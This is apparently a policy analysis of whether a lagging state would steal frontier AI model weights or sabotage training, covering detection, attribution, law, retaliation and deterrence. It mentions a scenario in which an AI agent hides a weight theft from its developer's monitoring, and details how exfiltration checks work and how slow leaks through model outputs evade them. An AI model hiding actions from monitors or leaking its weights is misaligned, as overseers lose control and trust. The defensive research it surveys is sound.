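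Tighter chip controls slow China's own progress, which widens the gap and makes a stolen model more valuable, but they also make the copy harder to use. Suppose the gap grew to nine months and a shortage of chips doubled d to four, with s at 0.5. Theft would then gain 9 − 2 = 7 months, more than the five in the original case. Controls could therefore increase China's incentive to steal weights even if they reduced what it could do with them.

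### What free models change for a state with no project

A state that has never trained a frontier model can now get something close to one without stealing it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

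Such a state would gain from theft only if the stolen model were better than these free ones. If open-weight models are four months behind and improve as fast as the leader's, the state effectively has a G of 4 and an s of 1, even though it does no research itself. If an inexperienced team took four months to get a stolen model running, the latest free one would by then be just as good. The state would gain more from theft if developers stopped releasing their weights, and Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are already starting to keep their best models to themselves.

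Sabotage requires the means to attack, but not an AI project of the state's own. It can delay the leader, but a state with no project can't use the extra time to build a rival model. It would have to hope that another country caught up or that the delay allowed time for an agreement.

The table applies the comparison to three types of state. The sabotage column assumes the same 5 per cent slowdown for ten months.

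| Type of state | Illustrative values | What it gains from theft | What it gains from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near rival with plenty of chips | G = 1, s = 1, d = 2 | Nothing, because its own model overtakes the copy before the copy is in use | Half a month, which halves the gap; twice the slowdown would bring it level |
| Near rival short of chips | G = 6, s = 0.5, d = 2 | Five months, after which the gap slowly grows again | Half a month, which hardly changes the gap but delays the leader slightly |
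| State with no project | G = 4, s = 1 (from free models), d = 4 or more | Nothing while free models keep pace; otherwise a working model that it can't improve | Half a month's delay to the leader, but no progress towards a model of its own |

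## Which is easier to detect and to trace to a state?

The leader must notice theft or sabotage before it can respond, and it must show which state was behind the operation to hold that state responsible. An AI company has a reasonable chance of catching someone who copies a large weights file. It notices large-scale sabotage immediately, but it may never recognise a carefully hidden fault in a training run as an attack. Identifying the state responsible usually takes longer than detecting the operation.

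### What gives a theft away

Stealing a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so any clues must come from the copying itself or from what the thief does afterwards.

Unusual outbound traffic is the most direct clue to a theft, and it exposes the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Servers that run a model predictably receive questions and send back answers, so a large transfer to an unfamiliar destination should stand out. Detection depends on trustworthy monitoring, which OpenBrain lacks when Agent-4 hides the second theft in the scenario.

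Misuse of staff access is harder to recognise because so many people use the weights legitimately. Dean assumed that at the end of 2024 about 1,000 employees of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could work with the weights in their daily research. An employee who copies files for a foreign government may act much as colleagues do. The ten or so people in Dean's poll of January 2025 also estimated the chance that a government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government tried to avoid it. Their estimates were 51 per cent for an American project and 32 per cent for a Chinese one.

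A rival's sudden jump in ability might also suggest theft, but it could have other causes, such as distillation, which American agencies say was used to make Kimi K3. A state that used a stolen model only inside its own research centres would show no jump, at least for a while.

### The chance of discovery within a month

The same ten or so people estimated a 46.9 per cent chance that, if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027, the American government would find out in under a month. Dean raised this chance "slightly" because the scenario has the government watching AI companies more closely by then, and so expected it to find out within four weeks.

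Before this small adjustment, the theft would probably stay secret for a month; after it, the theft probably wouldn't. *AI 2027* goes further and has OpenBrain notice the transfer itself. We can't tell from ten guesses which version is more realistic. The question also covers only the first month. If a thief needs two months to get the model running, a government that learned of the theft in the sixth week would still know before the copy was of any use.

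### Limits on outgoing data

A company that serves customers can't close every connection out of its data centres, but it can limit how much data leaves. Dean calls this the main challenge in reaching level 3 for weights. A thief could take the 10-terabyte model that Dean forecasts for April 2027 in two months at about 15 megabits a second, roughly the data rate of one high-quality video stream. A limit therefore has to be very strict to stop a patient thief.

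Limits on outgoing data protect smaller models less. The model Dean forecasts for December 2027 is half that size, so a thief could steal it in the same time at half the rate, or in half the time if the company kept its old limit. A thief can also compress the file, with some loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that theft could become far easier where companies set no limits on outgoing data.

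Even with strict limits, someone who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check for this. A model chooses each token partly at random, but its software derives the randomness from a starting number called a seed. If the company fixes the seed, a second, trusted computer can process the same question and check whether the customer received the expected answer. A mismatch may mean that someone tampered with the answer, but small rounding differences between chips also cause some mismatches.

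The check forces a thief to choose between speed and secrecy. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a company that sends out a terabyte of answers a day would take about one day without the check, but more than 200 days with it if the thief wanted to avoid detection. By then the leader would probably have a better model. A very fast theft is harder to stop because thousands of compromised servers could each send a small part of the file before anyone intervened.

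The difficulty is avoiding constant false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models and found that between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers differed somewhere from the trusted computer's version. An alarm set to go off at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous did so in nearly every honest series of answers. Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers and is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent.

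The method caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew it could sometimes avoid detection by leaking very slowly. On one model, the method missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token throughout the 250 answers tested. At that rate, and at four bytes of text per token, a thief would need about three years of the traffic that Rinberg and colleagues assume to extract 1 terabyte. The 10 kilobytes of recent research secrets that Dean thinks most worth guarding would take about one second of the same traffic. Such checks could make stealing weights impractically slow, but they do little to protect research secrets.

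The experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion weights, far smaller than the best commercial ones, and covered only theft through the model's answers. A thief who takes a backup copy of the weights, or an employee who carries them out on a drive, avoids the check.

### Why sabotage can look like bad luck

The victim of covert sabotage can usually see that a training run has stopped or is going badly. It then has to work out that someone caused the problem, and large training runs often fail for innocent reasons.

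Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for Meta's larger clusters.

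| Training at Meta | Chips | Failures | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours |
| Later run | about 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | about 2.6 hours |
| Largest cluster | about 100,000 | about 80 a day | 18 minutes |

The 2.6-hour figure is based on eight chips per server. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every 50 minutes, so Meta's estimate of 18 minutes suggests that failures increase faster than the number of chips.

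Engineers can explain most failures quickly because the machine reports an error. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that such failures usually take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. In three months, ByteDance's system identified 38,236 of them. It also identified 5,948 failures with no clear signal, such as runs that stalled without an error message. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one of these.

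The same symptom can also have several innocent causes. In one month of large training jobs, Wan and colleagues counted 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to. Faulty equipment or system software caused 21, and mistakes in the engineers' own code caused 41. Engineers change that code often during a run, so a recent update is an obvious explanation for a fault that follows it.

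A saboteur's most useful cover is silent data corruption, in which a chip makes calculation errors without reporting them. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. During Meta's training run on 32,000 chips, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the visible damage was 32 wrong numbers out of the model's 2 trillion.

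Meta looks for such faults by repeating identical training steps on different servers and comparing the results. This should also reveal tampering that affects only some machines. But if an attacker altered the same software on every server, the servers might all give the same wrong answer.

### The sabotage that stayed hidden for 20 years

Malware called fast16, whose oldest parts date from about 2005, seems to have worked this way. *Fast16*, a May 2026 report by the security company Symantec, found that the malware corrupted simulations of nuclear explosions. It stayed inactive until a simulation reached the density of uranium under the pressure of an exploding bomb, then gave the engineers false results. It also spread across the local network, so a second computer would give the same false results.

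According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the engineers would probably have concluded their design had failed. The physicist David Albright said lowering the true values by 1 to 5 per cent would probably not have looked unusual. Symantec is less sure, because an expert might have noticed that the altered values didn't fit the others.

The attackers apparently targeted a newer version of the simulation software first and added support for an older one later. Symantec suggests that the users saw something odd and went back to the old version. If so, the users noticed the effect of the sabotage but blamed the software.

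The malware might have stayed unknown if hackers had not in 2017 leaked a collection of American intelligence tools, one of which contained a reference to it. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne found a copy in 2019, and the company published its first analysis in April 2026. By contrast, Stuxnet went undetected for three years, until it spread outside Natanz and crashed other computers.

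Engineers today are more likely to suspect an attack, partly because of Stuxnet. But AI developers also rely on test results to decide which methods to keep, so false results could make them abandon one that works. Albright thinks fast16 could have wasted a lot of time and damaged morale. Neither Symantec nor Zero Day estimates how much delay fast16 caused, so its long secrecy doesn't show that it was effective.

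### Staying hidden limits the damage

A saboteur can't easily be both secret and effective, as Meta's figures for its largest cluster show. Each failure used to stop the whole cluster for about 10 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues cut this to about 3 minutes by letting most of the cluster keep training while the failed part restarts. Suppose a saboteur adds failures to a run that would normally take 90 days and have about 80 failures a day.

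| Extra failures a day | Delay with 10-minute stops | Delay with 3-minute stops |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 days | about 1 day |
| 16 | 30 days | about 4 days |
| 100 | the run never finishes | 30 days |

If ordinary failures happen independently, their number typically varies by about nine from day to day. Four extra failures a day would be hard to notice, sixteen would stand out within a week or so, and a hundred would be obvious on the first day. Faster recovery protects the company from sabotage as well as accidents, because the attacker has to cause many more failures to produce the same delay.

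Faults that damage the model without stopping the run follow a similar pattern. For *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues trained small language models 7,664 times while simulating a persistent fault in one chip. Between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs produced a model as good as normal. Faults in 1 per cent of training steps or fewer did not measurably affect the standard quality metric. More frequent faults could crash the run or produce a clearly worse model.

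Some faults escaped notice because the usual measure of progress looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from their proper values. The finished models did slightly worse on other tests. Such damage was rarer with the most compact number format, where runs mostly either recovered or crashed. The study simulated accidental faults in small models, so a saboteur who chose the fault carefully might do more harm.

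The results also varied widely. In one number format, even a fault present at every step usually left the model almost unharmed, but in the worst 5 per cent of runs its error measure was more than six times normal. A saboteur who relied on such faults couldn't be sure that the damage would be small enough to go unnoticed.

These difficulties fit the theory in Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations face trade-offs between speed, intensity and control. Finding a way into an unfamiliar system takes time, and affecting more of it makes discovery more likely. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major cyber operations in the Russia-Ukraine conflict. Maschmeyer (2022), replying to criticism from Healey (2022), added that cyber operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal. This would apply to a state trying to stop a rival within months.

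Sabotage also has to stay secret for longer than theft. A thief needs to avoid detection only until the copy is complete, since the owner can't recover it afterwards, but a hidden fault works only while it stays in place. Maschmeyer's summary in Lawfare points out that a victim that finds an intrusion can usually cancel the stolen passwords, repair the weakness and remove the malware.

### Tracing the operation to a state

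A state that steals model weights or covertly sabotages training tries to hide both the operation and its own role in it. If engineers mistake the sabotage for a broken chip, nobody will look for a culprit. A state that shuts down a data centre with a cyberattack can hide only its role, since the shutdown is obvious.

Even after sabotage is discovered, the evidence of who did it may be indirect. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that SentinelOne found signs that the United States may have developed fast16. According to Zero Day, the developer was likely the United States, Israel or another ally. Albright thinks Iran was the target but can't rule out North Korea or Syria. After two decades, the public case still rests on the leaked reference, the timing and the expertise the attack required.

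Physical attacks are usually easier to trace, since a drone leaves wreckage and investigators may be able to reconstruct its route. Iran's Revolutionary Guards openly claimed the strikes on Amazon's data centres, so attributing them required little investigation. A fire or power failure caused by an insider would be harder to attribute.

Investigators often trace hackers through the servers and tools they reuse. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY, which operated from May 2018 to June 2026. The group worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains behind the group's scanning and relay systems. Investigators could link the group to the Chinese state, but the seizure came eight years after it began work. A thief who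 stole a model early in such a campaign would have had plenty of time to use it.

### How AI agents change attribution

Attacks by AI agents may leave investigators less evidence. Lee recounts a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government in which, over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream, which described the attack, couldn't determine which AI model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but didn't name a source.

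Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because their makers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report criminal misuse. Attackers can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no AI company sees their requests. Even if investigators identified the model, its Chinese origin would be little evidence of who had used it, because anyone could have downloaded it.

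AI can also remove some of the traces that people leave, such as typing errors and personal habits, which can help investigators link attacks to the same people. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes an intrusion in September 2026 in which the attackers first typed commands by hand and made mistakes. The next day they switched to long, error-free commands that an AI had apparently written. But the new commands included comments that read like a model's reasoning, so AI left traces too.

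Groups that use AI can still be identified. According to Lee, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 saw Chinese state-linked groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models, but it could still identify the groups. AI may mainly make it harder to identify attackers who are new or who use fresh servers each time.

Motive may help investigators identify a thief more than a saboteur. Few states have both the means to steal frontier weights and the chips and engineers to make full use of them. If the thief lets outsiders use the model, the owner might also recognise the model's characteristic answers. Sabotage leaves no stolen copy to find, and it benefits every state behind the leader. If only one rival is close to catching up, the leader will probably suspect that rival first, and a third country could sabotage the leader in the hope that the rival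 gets the blame.

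## Which is likelier to provoke retaliation?

The usual view is that governments tolerate spying, because nearly all of them do it, but punish damage. If so, a lagging state whose operation is discovered and traced to it is less likely to face retaliation for copying model weights than for sabotaging a training run. International law and past cyber operations give this view some support, but they mostly concern ordinary secrets and damage. A government might react differently to losing something it thought decisive.

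### How the law treats theft

The fullest guide to the law on cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which 19 legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-backed centre in Estonia. It has no legal force, but more than 50 governments took part in meetings about the draft. In an article also called *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Jensen (2018), one of the experts, explains where the group disagreed.

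According to the manual, spying in peacetime doesn't in itself violate international law, but the method may. Most of the experts thought that copying data remotely from another country broke no rule, though a few thought such a theft could be severe enough to be illegal. If a spy copied the data inside the victim's country, for example with a USB drive, most thought the operation violated that country's sovereignty. On the majority view, then, China wouldn't break international law if its hackers copied an American model's weights from China, but it would if its agent copied the same file in California.

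Even where spying breaks no international rule, governments outlaw it at home. In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Schmitt and Vihul quote the legal scholar Quincy Wright, who wrote in 1962 that states spy with "a sense of wrong" and so have not established a right to do it.

### Where a ruined training run would fall

According to Schmitt and Vihul, who directed and edited the manual, the experts agreed that a remote attack violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or forces the victim to repair or replace equipment, such as hard drives. An attack that burned out chips would therefore be unlawful. The experts disagreed about milder effects. A hidden fault that spoiled a model's weights but left every chip working falls in this disputed area, since engineers could recover by loading an old checkpoint.

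An attack can also violate sovereignty by interfering with work that only a government does, such as key national defence activities. Sabotaging the training of a military AI model might therefore be unlawful even if it damaged no equipment. China's nationalised project in *AI 2027* would have a stronger claim to this protection than a private American company training a commercial model.

The United States might also find it awkward to complain. Gary Corn, a senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argued that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, not a rule that a state can break. Schmitt and Vihul reject this argument and think some governments avoid endorsing a firm rule because it would restrict their own operations.

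A cyberattack counts as a use of force, a much more serious breach, if its effects resemble those of a conventional attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) gives examples that include opening a dam to cause a flood and making aircraft crash. Wrecking a data centre might qualify, but setting training back by a month probably wouldn't.

| Operation | Likely legal status |
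|---|---|
| Hackers abroad copy the weights | Lawful, according to most of the manual's experts |
| An agent inside the leader's country copies them | Violates sovereignty, according to most of them |
| A hidden fault spoils a training run but damages no equipment | Disputed; more clearly unlawful if the work is for national defence |
| A cyberattack forces the leader to replace equipment | Violates sovereignty, and may be a use of force if the damage is severe |
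| A drone strikes a data centre | Use of force |

These distinctions affect how the victim may respond. If another state has broken the law, the victim may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful. They must be proportionate, fall short of force and be reversible as far as possible, but they needn't be of the same kind as the original offence. Jensen reports that the experts would allow a countermeasure that deleted data. If an agent stole the model on the leader's own soil, the leader might therefore be entitled to delete the thief's copies, though it would have to find them all. After a remote theft, most of the experts would give it no such right. It could still respond in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as expelling diplomats.

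A state's legal responsibility is also hard to prove when it works through private hackers. Jensen suggests that a state could supply the tools, pick the targets and set the date without meeting the legal test of "effective control". A government that felt gravely threatened might retaliate without such proof, but it would need some to win its allies' support.

### The agreement of 2015

The United States has tried to separate acceptable spying from unacceptable theft. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security.

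Chinese intrusions into American companies became less frequent for a time, though the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun in 2014. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two hackers, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long campaign against technology companies and others. American officials said the campaign broke the 2015 commitment. The known response was a criminal case against two people unlikely ever to stand trial, which suggests theft was then fairly safe for the state behind it.

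Stealing model weights could count as either national security spying or commercial theft, which the two presidents had distinguished. The same file can help an army find weaknesses in enemy networks and help a company sell software. China could describe a theft as ordinary national security spying, while the United States could call it the commercial theft that China had promised to stop.

### How states have answered cyber operations

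The best evidence on retaliation comes from a dataset of cyber operations between rival states, which Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen (not the lawyer cited above) maintain with Ryan Maness. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Jensen divided 272 operations between 2000 and 2016 into espionage, disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic) and degradation (damaging or destroying part of a network or its functions). They scored the severity of each operation, and of the strongest cyber reply within a year, on a ten-point scale on which 7 or more implies national-level damage and death. The table gives totals and percentages calculated from their figures.

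| Type of operation | Number | Share of all operations | Drew a cyber reply within a year | Drew a reply of severity 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 | 54% | 41 (28%) | 22 (15%) |
| Disruption | 89 | 33% | 30 (34%) | 7 (8%) |
| Degradation | 35 | 13% | 17 (49%) | 6 (17%) |
| All | 272 | 100% | 88 (32%) | 35 (13%) |

Nearly half of the damaging operations drew a reply of some kind, compared with just over a quarter of the espionage operations, which fits the usual view. But espionage was almost as likely to draw a reply of severity 4 or more, because more than half of the replies to it were that severe.

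Valeriano and Jensen attribute 25 of these 35 stronger replies to the United States, which was countering repeated Russian and Chinese operations. American operators typically waited inside the rival's networks, gathered intelligence and then struck at a specific threat. A state that steals American model weights would therefore be stealing from the country most inclined to retaliate strongly, at least in cyberspace.

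In Valeriano and Jensen's table, 30 of the 88 replies scored higher in severity than the operation that prompted them, 39 scored the same and 19 scored lower. Escalation was therefore more common than their conclusion, that replies are rarely more severe than the original operation, suggests. But most of the increases began from a severity of only 1 or 2, just one reply of any kind reached 6, and states stopped well short of war.

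The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes an update by the same research group that extends the data to 2020 and covers 433 incidents. Espionage made up 61 per cent, disruption 28 per cent and degradation 10.7 per cent, and no incident scored above 6. The summary doesn't report how often each type drew a response, but it mentions Iran's later destructive attack on Albania, after which Albania expelled Iranian diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause.

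The dataset would count neither of Albania's responses as a cyber reply. It also leaves out sanctions and criminal charges, which are common responses to theft, so the 28 per cent for espionage understates how often spying had consequences. It can't include sabotage that nobody recognised. States also presumably avoided the attacks they thought most likely to provoke a strong response.

The percentages also apply only to operations that somebody discovered and traced to a state. If the American government had a 47 per cent chance of learning of a theft within a month, as in Dean's poll, and 28 per cent of discovered thefts drew a cyber reply, a thief would face about a 13 per cent chance of one. The rate for degradation was 49 per cent, so a saboteur would face a lower risk than the thief if its chance of discovery were below about 27 per cent. A well-hidden fault in a training run might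 be that hard to discover, unlike an attack that shut down a data centre.

### What surveys of the American public show

Public opinion may also affect whether a government retaliates. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans care how an attack happens as well as what it does. They used nine scenarios of an attack on an American power plant (Schneider 2018, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*). The attacker used a cyberattack, a conventional weapon or a nuclear weapon, and the result was economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. The researchers then measured support for retaliatory air strikes.

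Americans were less willing to retaliate after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects, according to a summary on the political science site Good Authority. The reason isn't clear. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of support for retaliation, notes that people's psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism are similar.

The result suggests that sabotaging a data centre by hacking it would cause less public pressure for retaliation than bombing it, even if the damage were equal. It provides little evidence about theft, since all nine scenarios were attacks.

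A poll about the SolarWinds hack is more relevant to spying. In that operation, discovered in late 2020, Russian hackers got into American government and company networks through altered software updates. According to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, half of the women surveyed supported sanctions, 27 per cent a cyberattack and 13 per cent a physical response. Only 12 per cent opposed any retaliation, although women tend to support offensive action less than men do. So most people wanted some punishment for what was chiefly espionage, but few women wanted force.

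Other surveys also found restraint. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a study of 800 online workers in which 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred stronger options. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans favour answering a cyberattack in kind but will go further as the economic damage and casualties increase. Ruining a training run could cause great economic damage but wouldn't kill anyone.

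Doubt about the culprit also reduces support for retaliation, as *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found in an experiment with 2,025 Americans, though the effect depended partly on whom respondents suspected. A covert operation may therefore weaken public demand for a response even if intelligence agencies are privately confident about who did it.

These results are hard to apply to the most capable AI models. A power plant can be rebuilt, and respondents had no reason to think that losing one would decide a contest between great powers. The public might not hear about a theft of weights until after the government had responded.

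### Why a stolen model might be treated differently

In *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, Marks (2019) quotes Schneider describing an emerging consensus that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory". But the evidence comes from a fairly calm period. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations have worked as a pressure-release valve during the relative peace since 1991 by giving leaders a non-lethal way to respond. They warn that the risks can change quickly with relations between states. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

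A government that expected AI to give its rival a decisive advantage might treat the theft of its model weights as a strategic loss. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the American president retaliates for such a theft with cyberattacks. The United States already treats AI as more than an ordinary commercial secret. An October 2024 national security memorandum made protecting American AI from foreign spies a top intelligence priority.

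The leader also has a practical reason to retaliate soon after a theft, because sabotage while the thief is still adapting the model to its own chips could reduce what the thief gains. After a failed attack on a training run, the leader can repair the damage and continue, so retaliation would mainly serve to discourage another attempt. A leader might therefore have a stronger reason to retaliate for a successful theft than for sabotage that delayed its training by a few days.

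The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets is evidence against expecting theft to provoke a violent response. Few stolen secrets have mattered more, yet Britain and the United States prosecuted the spies and didn't attack the Soviet bomb project. But they didn't catch the spy Klaus Fuchs until early 1950, after the first Soviet test, when attacking the project would have meant attacking a country with the bomb. A state leading in AI that learned of a theft within weeks would still have time to act, and could use a cyberattack instead of bombers.

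### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

The distinction between theft and sabotage also matters only if the victim can tell which one it has found. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma. A state may break into a rival's network for defensive reasons, such as learning what the rival can do, but the rival sees an intruder who could also cause damage. Each side then responds to the other's precautions as if they were threats.

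*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, applies this to a crisis between the United States and China. Most cyberattacks require getting into the target's systems beforehand, which can be hard to tell from spying. Buchanan and Cunningham found that the danger would be present in a future crisis, although leaders on both sides might choose to avoid it. Official American policy and Chinese writings both recognise the problem.

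The Volt Typhoon intrusions are the best-known recent case. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators, in some cases at least five years earlier. The targets had little value for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement. At an AI company, the choice of target would not reveal the intruder's purpose in this way, because secrets worth stealing and training runs worth sabotaging sit on closely connected systems.

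An engineer who found an intruder near a model's weights would have to consider both theft and sabotage, because someone who can read the file may also be able to change it. The company might stop training while it checked for tampering. A state that only wanted to steal could therefore delay the leader by accident and face retaliation for sabotage it never intended.

Mistaking espionage for an attack would be far more dangerous in a nuclear system. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) warns that a state might make this mistake about an intrusion into its nuclear deterrent. If governments came to see frontier AI as comparably important to their survival, an intrusion whose purpose was unclear could cause similar alarm.

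Changes in American strategy may make theft more likely to provoke retaliation. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen argued that the more aggressive approach Cyber Command adopted in 2018 would lead great powers to treat every intrusion as preparation for an attack. If they are right, stealing a model is less likely to be tolerated than past spying was.

### What the United States has said and done in 2026

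The American response to copying has so far been much milder than the one in *AI 2027*. When the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, they said it threatened American technological leadership. But the immediate measures they recommended were all steps for AI companies to take, such as detecting suspicious accounts and sharing information with each other. Washington's new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad also put pressure on China's AI industry without attacking it.

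This restraint is only weak evidence of how the government would respond to the theft of a model's weights. Distillation uses answers that a company has chosen to sell, and the government may see little reason to risk a wider conflict over models already on the market.

In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues proposed a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. They argued that the United States had made no clear commitment to protect privately owned AI systems and hadn't said what would happen to a state that attacked them. A rival might therefore judge the risk of either theft or sabotage acceptable. A deterrence strategy ranks first in importance in their table of priorities, which draws on a workshop of 14 experts.

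Gekker and colleagues propose a strategy that combines a detailed, mostly secret framework to guide officials with a shorter public statement to warn rivals without listing an exact punishment for every act. They include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences among the possible responses to the theft of weights or an attack on AI infrastructure, but leave to further research how the response to theft should differ from the response to sabotage. Their proposal therefore doesn't settle which would be more dangerous for the attacker.

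They also describe several ways the strategy could backfire. If the United States made rigid threats, it might have to choose between escalating and looking weak. If it publicly named AI systems as strategic assets, it might draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are. The United States can usually identify who is behind a major cyber operation but finds this harder to prove in public, so it would have to decide in advance how far to act on evidence it couldn't show.

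Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit that month, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If the United States found an intruder but didn't know whether the aim was theft or sabotage, it could use the channel to ask China for an explanation before retaliating, although China would have good reason to deny everything in either case.

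## Why do some strategists expect sabotage rather than theft?

Some strategists expect a lagging state to sabotage a rival that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They think the state would fear retaliation less than the consequences of doing nothing. The best-known case for this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They called the standoff they expected Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because either could still destroy the other in return.

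### The argument for sabotage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect that a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. The rivals couldn't rely on its promises. Russia, for instance, wouldn't be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

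A lead of a few months might be enough to produce this monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Research might then speed up so much that a rival slightly behind could never catch up. Because people would supervise little of this work, the leader might also lose control of what it built, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.

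The projects are easy to damage. Data centres for frontier training are so large and give off so much heat that a state can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and money from research.

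Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals will threaten to sabotage any project that seems about to give one state a monopoly, and that the leader, knowing this, will hold back or negotiate. The sabotage would come before the leader had done any harm, whereas a nuclear power threatens to strike back if attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible, since a leader that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out.

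In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of this debate, Delaney reduced the argument to three claims and estimated how likely each was if the previous ones held. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
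| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Delaney multiplies the probabilities of the three claims and describes the result, about 25 per cent, as the chance that this contest slows AI by at least six months. But the first two claims are enough to produce that delay, and their combined probability is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way.

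These are one analyst's judgments, and they differ greatly from Dean's forecast, in which a year of Chinese hacking delays OpenBrain by about ten days. This is partly because Delaney considers much more than hacking. The possible attacks include hiring American criminals to damage power connections, assassinating researchers, firing missiles at data centres and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out its electronics. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to choose the more violent ones.

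### Why not just copy the model?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a sequence of measures that begins with espionage. A state's spies find out what the rival is building and how close it is to finishing, so that the state knows what to attack and when. Covert sabotage comes next, followed by open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres.

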